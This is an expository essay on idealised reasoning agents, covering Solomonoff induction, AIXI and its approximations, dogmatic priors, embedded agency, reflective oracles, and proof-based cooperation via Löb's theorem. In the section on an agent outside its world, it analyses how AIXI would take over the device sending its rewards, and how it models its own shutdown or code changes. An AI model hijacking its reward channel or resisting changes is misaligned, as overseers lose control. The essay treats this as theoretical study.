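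How we handle the cut also matters. *Computing the Digits in π* (Offner, 2015) describes Leonhard Euler's method for speeding up series that converge slowly. For Leibniz's series, it amounts to averaging each pair of neighbouring partial sums, then averaging the averages, and so on. The first four partial sums are 4, 2.667, 3.467 and 2.895, and repeated averaging gives 3.162. This reduces the error to 0.02, a twelfth of the fourth partial sum's error, without adding any terms.

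Shannon's paper describes two forms of perfect chess, a complete search and a complete dictionary, which differ in how useful they are when shortened. A dictionary with a trillion entries would still omit nearly all of the 10⁴³ positions. Programs use partial dictionaries only for standard openings and for endings with few pieces. A shortened search is useful in any position, but only if an evaluation function is applied where the search stops. Without one, a program that looked three moves ahead couldn't distinguish between most moves, since few of them lead to checkmate that soon. The definition of perfect play doesn't specify the evaluation function or give any reason to prefer the shortened search to the shortened dictionary.

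The commenter was right that limited search was a good design and that the perfect player contributed to it. Shannon's practical programs use the same tree and the same minimax rule, and programmers could prove that alpha-beta is safe only because minimax defined the answer it had to preserve. But nostalgebraist's point still holds, because the same design fails in Nau's game, where the perfect player is just as well defined. Limited search works in chess because material is a good guide to who will win and positions usually change gradually. Shannon could not deduce from the perfect player which shortened version would work best. He preferred type B, and type A overtook it only after alpha-beta and about twenty years of faster computers.

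## AIXI, an ideal learning agent with unlimited computation

A chess program starts with the rules of the game, but most agents have to find out how their world works. Marcus Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to state exactly. He had proposed AIXI in 2000 as a way to state them. AIXI is an imaginary agent that begins with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns to predict them from what it observes, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

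### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI uses a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Given a sequence of bits, the method calculates how likely the next bit is to be 0 or 1. It considers every program that could run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the observed sequence, then combines the remaining programs' predictions of the next bit in proportion to their weights.

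Suppose we have seen 010101. On some machine, a 10-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 15-bit program prints "01" three times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight. If we ignore all other programs, the next bit is 0 with probability 32/33, about 97%. If it is 0, we discard the longer program.

Solomonoff induction has an error bound that covers the whole future. Let μ be the true source of the data, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At each step, we take the difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible outcome, square it, and add up the squares. The expected total over all steps is at most

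K(μ) ln 2

For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is 693. Being wrong by 10 percentage points about a single bit adds 0.02, so errors that large can occur at most about 35,000 times on average, even in an endless sequence. The bound holds because the weighted vote includes the true source, so it always assigns a sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability. Persistent errors would eventually push the assigned probability below that minimum.

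This is an advantage over logical induction, which has no such bound. But the bound doesn't specify when the errors will happen, and no program can calculate K(μ) in general. No program can carry out the vote exactly either, because some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and no general method can identify them all.

### Choosing actions

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept xₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give Hutter's rule in a single line. In slightly simpler notation, the chosen action is

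arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₙ) Σ(xₙ) [rₜ + … + rₙ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that gives the largest value. AIXI plans up to and including cycle n. Each q is a program that might be running the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length. The last sum includes only programs that output exactly the percepts x₁ to xₙ when given the actions a₁ to aₙ.

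The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's weight for one possible history, and it multiplies the reward still to come in that history. The rest is minimax, except that AIXI adds up the weighted values of everything the environment might do instead of assuming the opponent's best reply.

For example, suppose AIXI has two cycles left and two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Two equally short programs fit AIXI's experience so far, and button B always gives 1 in one of them and always gives 0 in the other. Pressing A twice gives a total of 1. Pressing B first gives 0.5 on average and reveals which program is running. AIXI can then press B again for 1 or switch to A for 0.5, so the average total is 1.25. AIXI therefore tries B first without a separate instruction to explore, although we will see that its rule doesn't always make it explore enough.

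Hutter's rule rests on assumptions that no real machine satisfies, or that may fail for one:

- AIXI has unlimited computation.
- Some program could generate everything AIXI observes.
- AIXI is outside its environment and affects it only through its actions.
- Nothing AIXI does can corrupt the reward signal.

It also requires a choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another.

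### Limited computation

AIXI isn't computable. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes an algorithm that produces a series of trial actions and eventually settles on the right one, but we can never be sure that it has settled.

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most time t per cycle. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all of these programs. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of how much reward it will earn, and AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* calls this procedure a "best vote". A program could win by overestimating its reward, so AIXItl admits only programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate.

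Hutter claims that AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent limited to program length l and time t per cycle. But AIXItl itself exceeds the time limit, because it needs about t × 2ˡ per cycle. For programs of only 100 bits running for a microsecond each, that is 4 × 10¹⁶ years per action.

Veness and colleagues built an approximation that runs on an ordinary computer. They replaced the exhaustive look-ahead with a tree search, similar to AlphaZero's, that randomly samples possible futures. They also replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set, prediction suffix trees, which predict each bit from a limited number of recent bits (32 to 96 in their experiments). As in AIXI, simpler models get more weight.

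Their program learned eight small tasks without being told the rules. In one, called Tiger, one door hides a tiger (a reward of −100) and the other a pot of gold (+10). The agent can listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1, and it hears correctly 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent can listen only while sitting and open a door only while standing. The table shows the experience and search time the program needed to perform nearly optimally on six of the tasks. The last column gives its average reward when the researchers replaced the tree search with a simpler method that chose one action and simulated random play after it.

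| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Average reward, tree search | Average reward, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
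| Kuhn poker (a three-card game) | 5 million | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The program matched or beat two rival learning methods on every task that allowed a comparison. The researchers also tried it on a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The program learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

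The main limitations Veness and colleagues acknowledge are that their models can't handle anything as complex as real images or sound, and that planning far enough ahead to explore as AIXI does would take too much computation, so they added random exploration. They do prove that the smaller system's total squared prediction error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles, if each percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles in a way that doesn't change over time. They also argue, without a complete proof, that the program's average reward approaches the best possible if no mistake in the environment is permanent.

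These are respectable results for 2009, but the tasks were tiny, and simple look-ahead did nearly as well on most of them. Both main components came from existing methods, one for compressing data and the other for searching game trees. AIXI contributed a reason to combine them and a description of what the combination should approximate.

### Choosing the reference machine

For prediction, the choice of universal machine has a limited effect on the error bound. If a c-bit program lets machine B imitate machine A, then every source of data takes at most c more bits to describe on B than on A, so the bound rises by at most c ln 2. That increase could still be large for someone who needs good predictions soon. On a machine with no programs shorter than a million bits, the bound guarantees nothing useful about the first thousand predictions.

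AIXI is much more sensitive. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a suitable choice of machine can make it follow almost any policy, however bad. They start with an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, and some computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Then they define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 for ever once it deviates. The biased mixture is

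½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small number. Its shares of the total weight are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

Let ε be 0.01, and scale rewards so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. The environment ν then has about 99% of the weight. If AIXI deviates from π, it expects 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so deviating is worth less than 0.01. If π is to do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0.02, AIXI will do nothing, even if some other action would earn nearly 1. Experience never corrects this, because ν and ξ predict the same percepts for an agent that follows π. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

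In their sequence prediction example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior copies π and averages 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would average by guessing randomly. If AIXI maximises only the next reward, the threat of future punishment has no effect and it predicts well.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, this prior makes percepts independent of actions, so every action looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from acting.

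Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. Requiring that a machine can easily imitate a standard one isn't enough. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to do so. Those bits would raise Solomonoff's error bound by about 5, but they can determine everything AIXI does.

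A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it corrects its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, even with a dogmatic prior, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

These results undermine earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. In 2003 Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". One argument used a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if the measure uses a different one. Another argument was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well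 in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any two policies that eventually choose different actions, some environment rewards the first choice for ever and punishes the second.

With added exploration, an agent can eventually perform as well on average as the best policy from its current position, whatever the machine. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore described in 2013, does this, but it takes exploratory actions that it predicts are very dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, since no policy does better once the agent is inside. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard would be.

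### An agent outside its world

In Hutter's model, AIXI and its environment are separate machines that exchange only actions and percepts. Neither can access the other's working memory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who looks at the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating her. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on. Its computer needs electricity, and people can change its code.

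Suppose AIXI controls a robot that could cut the power cable to AIXI's own computer. A program q can predict that cutting the cable will lead to blank observations and zero reward forever, which may be reason enough for AIXI to avoid it. But under AIXI's decision rule, AIXI still chooses the best action in every later cycle, so the rule can't represent a future in which AIXI makes no more choices, or one in which someone has changed AIXI's code to choose the worst action.

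The mathematics allows an environment to stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter mention that we could interpret this as the agent's death, but they use it mainly as a technical device. It would be a strange model of death, because cycles that never happen contribute zero reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than dying. Subtracting 1 from every reward should not change the agent's preferences, but it would make dying at least as good as any other outcome.

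The boundary also matters for the reward signal. Hutter imagines that people will send AIXI rewards to teach it what is good and bad, but the formula includes only the number rₜ, not the reason it was sent. If AIXI could take over the device that sends the rewards, and its experience supported programs that predict this, it would do so whenever it expected more reward that way than from getting rewards as people intended. AIXI would still be maximising its expected reward, but it would no longer serve the purpose people had for it.

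An obvious way to remove the boundary is to let AIXI predict its own actions as well as its percepts, using one universal mixture for the whole history. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, and Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove it. They found that the mixture can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each percept copies the action just taken, if an adversary chooses the actions. But they found that a standard correction, which rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, lets the mixture learn any deterministic environment. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose the adversarial actions itself, so it remains unclear whether this version of AIXI behaves well.

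### Environments that contain other agents

Solomonoff's method doesn't need the true environment to be computable, as long as some computable model comes close. Veness and colleagues give a more general form of the error bound:

−ln w + D

where w is the weight of any model in the mixture and D measures how far that model diverges from the truth over the whole sequence. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is an uncomputable number near 0.51. A model that says 0.5 adds only about 0.0002 to the bound with each toss, and more precise models add less. So for prediction, this assumption can be slightly false without doing much harm.

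The guarantee that AIXI will learn to predict its environment doesn't apply when that environment contains another AIXI. AIXI considers only environments that a program could generate (or approximate from below), and it isn't such a program itself. If two AIXIs meet, each is therefore in an environment to which it gives no weight. The guarantee requires what economists call a grain of truth, which means that a player's beliefs give some positive weight to what the other players will actually do. Restricting AIXI to a smaller set of environments doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that plans perfectly against everything in the set usually needs more computation than anything in it.

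In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor avoided this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask whether it will probably print 1, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle prevents this paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly on the borderline. Here it says yes half the time, so the program prints 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

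AIXI can use the oracle to plan, and the environments it considers can use the oracle too. Those environments then include worlds containing another such agent, so AIXI's beliefs contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely. They consider the agent's still unlimited computation a serious limitation, which makes it unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

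*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) combines reflective oracles with self-prediction. Its agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings, and gives simpler universes more weight. A universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent starts out expecting others to behave somewhat like itself, which makes its own choices evidence about theirs.

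This can change what the agent does. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. In standard game theory, each player should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But suppose an agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability p. It expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it should cooperate if p is above 5/7 (about 71%), as it is against an exact copy of itself, where p is 1.

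Whether this is a correction or a mistake depends on a long-running dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that an agent would most welcome learning it had taken, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential answer for embedded agents. A causal theorist would reply that choosing to cooperate doesn't make the other player cooperate. But both sides can accept the mathematical point that a model without a boundary between agent and environment lets an agent learn about others from its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, if their agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to a situation where each does nearly as well as possible by its own beliefs.

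### An ideal that searches over all strategies

nostalgebraist, whose point about truncated series came up in connection with chess, has a more basic objection to theories like AIXI. Call the strategies that a real agent could carry out S. The theory defines ideal behaviour by a rule R, which says roughly "use your observations to find the best strategies in S, and follow them". R does well because it can draw on every strategy in S, but R itself is usually not in S. Solomonoff's mixture covers computable predictors and isn't computable. Logical induction competes with polynomial-time traders and takes longer than polynomial time.

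Any agent we can build is a single member of S. If it averages over several models or prefers simple ones, that is part of its one strategy. According to nostalgebraist, we can therefore learn from R only about the extra benefit of doing these things on a scale that no real agent can manage. A good agent may behave much like R without searching S. nostalgebraist compares calling such an agent an approximation of R to saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule of consulting all possible players and weighting their advice by their past results.

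Each program in the Solomonoff mixture is a way of predicting, and the error bound compares the mixture with the best of them. One commenter was therefore too literal in replying that Solomonoff induction only makes predictions and has no strategies to choose between. R can be uncomputable even if everything in S is computable, because computing R would require determining which programs will never produce an answer. The same commenter had doubted that this was possible.

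The commenter also argued that we need general theories even when we can't apply them directly, just as engineers who build aeroplanes need fluid dynamics. nostalgebraist agreed that general theories can be valuable and denied only that this kind can explain why one implementation works better than another. The comparison with fluid dynamics doesn't answer this objection, because engineers can use the equations of fluid dynamics to calculate the lift of a particular wing, whereas AIXI's formula doesn't predict how well a particular learning program will play Pac-Man.

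A better reply from the same discussion is that we can start from the ideal and add assumptions until the problem becomes manageable. The commenter's example was software that compares two scans of a scene to work out how a depth camera has moved. An exact solution is too slow, but a fast method exists if the scans differ mainly by a simple shift, rotation or stretch. When the software fails, its designers can check that assumption first. Veness and colleagues' program fits this description well. They replaced the set of all programs that AIXI considers with models that look back a limited distance, so they can say that their program will do badly where such models do.

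The program by Veness and colleagues also shows that searching over a whole set of strategies is sometimes practical. There are more than 10²² prediction suffix trees that look back at most seven bits. Because the trees share most of their parts, the program can average over all of them exactly by updating a few numbers for each new bit. Veness and colleagues use the same error bound for this small mixture as for Solomonoff's enormous one. So in this case the ideal theory contributed a result that a real agent can use, a proof that averaging adds little error compared with knowing the best model in advance.

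nostalgebraist could answer that the program is still only one computable strategy among many, and that the theory doesn't explain why suffix trees suit these tasks or why this average is quick to compute. I think that is right, and it is a serious limit on what AIXI can tell a designer. But the objection goes too far in claiming that we can learn only what no practical agent could use.

nostalgebraist concluded that a theory for embedded agents would have to put the ideal under the same constraints as the agents it judges. Reflective oracles meet half of this demand. An AIXI with such an oracle belongs to the class of agents that it reasons about, so R is in S. But S now consists of machines with access to an imaginary oracle, and nobody can build any of them.

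## Agents that reason by mathematical proof

A program can try to prove what another program will do instead of consulting a reflective oracle. Real computers can search for proofs, but only of limited length. Theorists have studied two cases in which an agent acts only on what it can prove. In the first, two programs read each other's code and decide whether to cooperate. In the second, an agent decides whether to hand over control to a successor. The same theorem of logic makes cooperation possible in the first case and makes the handover difficult in the second.

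### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers. Proofs are strings of symbols, which we can code as numbers, so some sentences of PA are in effect about PA's own proofs. Let □φ be the sentence "φ has a proof in PA". Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is:

if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ

In words, PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway.

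This is odd, because most mathematicians would accept the conditional for any φ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. It seems safe to claim that if the hypothesis has a proof, it is true. But if PA could prove that claim, it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. If φ is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

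The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

1. If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has a proof.
2. PA proves that if "φ → χ" and φ both have proofs, so does χ.
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Gödel's methods also provide a sentence ψ that refers to itself, for which PA proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

Suppose ψ has a proof. Then "□ψ → φ" has one too, and by the third fact so does □ψ. Combining them gives a proof of φ. This reasoning can take place inside PA, so PA proves □ψ → □φ. We assumed that PA proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ. That is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. By the first fact, PA then proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

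### Programs that read each other's code

In Critch's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing.

In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, both get 2, and neither can do better by submitting something else. Moshe Tennenholtz later called such a pair a program equilibrium. But adding a comment to one copy's code makes both programs defect. A program could instead run the other to see what it does, but two programs that both try this will simulate each other for ever.

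Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a program called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as everything PA proves is true.

What FairBot does against a copy of itself is less obvious. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, and one might expect each program to wait in vain for the other to commit. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

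The two copies cooperate. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if φ has a proof, and PA can verify this, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so each copy finds the proof it searches for. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft.

The programs don't have to be identical. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second program cooperates with the first". PA proves □A → B and □B → A. Any proof of "A and B" yields proofs of A and B separately, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). Löb's theorem again gives A and B. The programs can be written in different languages and can even use somewhat different axioms.

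Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other if they search for long enough, even though the rule sounds kind. When the program faces a copy of itself, a proof that it defects would make it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both copies find it.

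Barasz and colleagues place FairBot in a larger class they call modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action based on whether certain statements can be proved. These statements concern only how its opponent acts against it and against some simpler modal agents. The outcome between any two modal agents depends only on the logical formulas that define them, and a computer can work it out in finite time. A modal agent also treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always behave alike, even if their code differs.

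The modal agent PrudentBot corrects what Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's main fault, which is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. They point out that many things cooperate blindly, including a cold virus that does not mutate into something worse, and that nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with the unconditional cooperator.

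This second check needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against the unconditional defector because no proof of that program's cooperation exists. To prove that a sentence has no proof in PA, PA would have to prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything. PA cannot do this if it is consistent, so PrudentBot makes the second check in PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent.

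A causal decision theorist would object to this cooperation too, because neither FairBot's answer affects the other's. Critch replies that FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can gain by defecting against it.

Barasz and colleagues answer the question of whether intelligent agents will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas with "In a word, no, not yet", mainly because their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations.

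### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot considers proofs of any length. A program that searched this way would run forever whenever no proof existed, so it would never defect. Critch's bounded FairBot looks only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. If k is tiny, no useful proof is short enough, and two copies defect. It is not obvious whether they cooperate when k is large, because the proof of Löb's theorem takes several steps and the length of each now matters.

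Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. The costly step is the third fact. A proof that a k-character proof exists may be longer than k characters, and Critch writes E(k) for the length it may need. His theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on k, and a search limit f(k). Suppose the proof system proves, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

Then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided that f(k) grows faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. The logarithm appears because the proof has to include the number k, and writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits.

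Based on known ways of encoding proofs, Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed proof system, but he does not prove it. If he is right, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k. The bounded FairBot's limit is k itself, which is far more than enough for large k. When k is a trillion, its base-2 logarithm is only about 40. Two bounded FairBots therefore cooperate once k is above the threshold.

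Above the threshold, the bounded program does exactly what the ideal one does, so the limit is regular and no error remains. Few idealisations can be removed this cleanly. Critch proves that the threshold exists but does not establish how large it is.

Critch also extends the result to programs with different code and different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a suitable proof within its basic limit plus an allowance for the length of its opponent's code. If E(k) is proportional to k, an allowance that grows slightly faster than that length is enough. Any two such programs cooperate once both basic limits exceed some common threshold.

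Critch and colleagues describe programs that search for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order, up to a limit. Even with a limit, this can be impractically slow, since an alphabet of just two symbols gives about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold also for real verification software, which uses heuristics to find proofs faster.

It is less clear that the PrudentBot result holds for bounded agents. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for such agents with the right settings, but Critch and colleagues were unsure in 2022 whether existing logic could establish this. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to cases in which one program has to prove that another program's search fails. They could not settle some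 of these cases, though they confirmed the bounded FairBot result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each proof.

Such proofs are difficult for a reason that a simple program can illustrate. The program searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search can't succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so the program defects. If every failed search had a proof, within its own length limit, that it fails and of what the program does next, this search would have found that proof. Some failed searches must therefore have no proof of their failure that is short enough to fit within their own limit.

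Duclaux and colleagues give an example in which this affects cooperation. One program defects if it can prove that its opponent is a particular program, and otherwise cooperates. Its search fails against the bounded FairBot, so it cooperates. But FairBot will cooperate only if it can prove, within its own limit, that the other program's search fails. Whether a proof that short exists depends on an open problem about the lengths of consistency proofs. FairBot may therefore defect against a program that is certain to cooperate with it.

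PrudentBot has the same difficulty, because it must prove that FairBot finds no proof of the unconditional defector's cooperation. In the ideal case, moving to PA+1 solves this. A bounded agent can only be given a larger search limit, and nobody has shown that a limit of about the same size is enough. So when search is limited, FairBot's cooperation with its copy is established, but PrudentBot's more discriminating behaviour is not yet.

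### Imperfect knowledge of the other program

The cooperation results also assume that each program reads the other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues relax this by giving each program only the probability that it faces each possible opponent. They prove that if each player can always swap in a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. They also computed the results of matches among eight programs, including the bounded FairBot, at different levels of transparency. More transparency generally led to more cooperation, with a few exceptions at low levels.

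Language models can read code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. With the strategies' names removed, the best model tested was right 88% of the time. That accuracy is useful, but it falls short of FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, which depends on never wrongly predicting cooperation.

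In a second experiment, a model wrote programs to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and rewrote them nine times after seeing its opponent's code and the results. The first versions analysed the opponent's code most. Later versions relied mostly on what had happened in earlier rounds, like tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used no formal proofs, and repetition gives players an ordinary reason to cooperate, so the experiment does not test FairBot's kind of cooperation.

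Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, comes closer. A language model reads both players' strategies, which are written in ordinary English, and decides whether one player shares a sum of money or takes it all. A strategy called Mirror shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets its copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule, as they are for FairBot. The model chose to share. Mirror also finished first of nine strategies, sharing with every opponent except the one that always takes. But no theorem guarantees that another model would have Mirror share with its copy. The same model also made the decisions for both sides, so the result is weak evidence about separate agents.

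Glass claims that cooperation based on proof breaks down when someone rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. This is true of programs that look for exact copies, but Barasz and colleagues proved that cooperation between modal agents survives the rewrite whenever Peano arithmetic can prove that the two versions behave alike. The criticism is stronger against bounded agents, because a rewritten program may need a proof that is too long to find.

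### An agent that must approve its successor

Suppose a program controls the gates of a reservoir and opens one only if it can prove that no flood will follow. Engineers offer it a faster replacement that uses the same rule and axioms. The old program will hand over control only if it can prove that no flood will follow whenever the new one opens a gate.

The old program can easily prove that the new program will open a gate only after proving that this is safe. But it also needs to know that whatever the new program proves is true. For each opening, it needs to prove □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ is true), where φ is "this opening is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove that conditional only for openings it can already prove safe. It could work through particular decisions in advance, but a faster successor is meant to handle cases that the old program has not worked out.

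Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, which became known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. It arises even though the successor's reasoning is just as reliable as the original's. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine about to rewrite its own code can't even affirm that its reasoning is sound before the change.

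One way around this obstacle is to let each agent trust a slightly weaker one. We can strengthen PA by adding a reflection axiom for each sentence φ: if PA proves φ, then φ is true. An agent with these axioms can approve a successor that uses plain PA. Adding further layers of axioms allows more generations, but each successor has one layer fewer, so an agent that starts with 100 layers can approve a chain of only 100 successors.

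*Paradoxes of rational agency* also describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. So the obstacle does not rule out every endless chain of agents that rely on proof.

Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also arises outside arithmetic, in standard logics of knowledge and belief, where □φ means that an agent knows or believes φ. These logics have counterparts of the three facts behind Löb's theorem, and many also have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the language allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem then makes every sentence provable. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid this while keeping a defensible account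 of human-like knowledge and belief.

### Whether real agents would meet the obstacle

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One paper described a partial method for theorem-proving software to reason about its own reliability. An outside reviewer noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself. Replying for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed and said that practical problems with the software had slowed the follow-up work.

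Two of the funder's advisers doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. One thought it would probably not affect agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, but that reasonable people could disagree because nobody knows what reliable AI systems will look like. The other expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it helps but do not decide everything by proving theorems. This adviser also suggested adding reflection axioms for any finite number of generations, or letting an agent improve one component at a time.

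Soares agreed with most of the first adviser's view, and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He said that MIRI used logic because it was the main mathematical tool for claims such as "this program outputs 7", not because MIRI was trying to build AI out of theorem provers. MIRI had tried improving one component at a time and found that it did not help. Adding finitely many axioms did help "in a sense", but he thought it treated a symptom of a deeper gap in theories of reasoning.

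He disagreed more firmly about heuristics, arguing that if they approximate something that would not work, they probably won't work well either. He added that diagonalisation, the construction of self-referential sentences or programs to defeat a method, also occurs outside logic.

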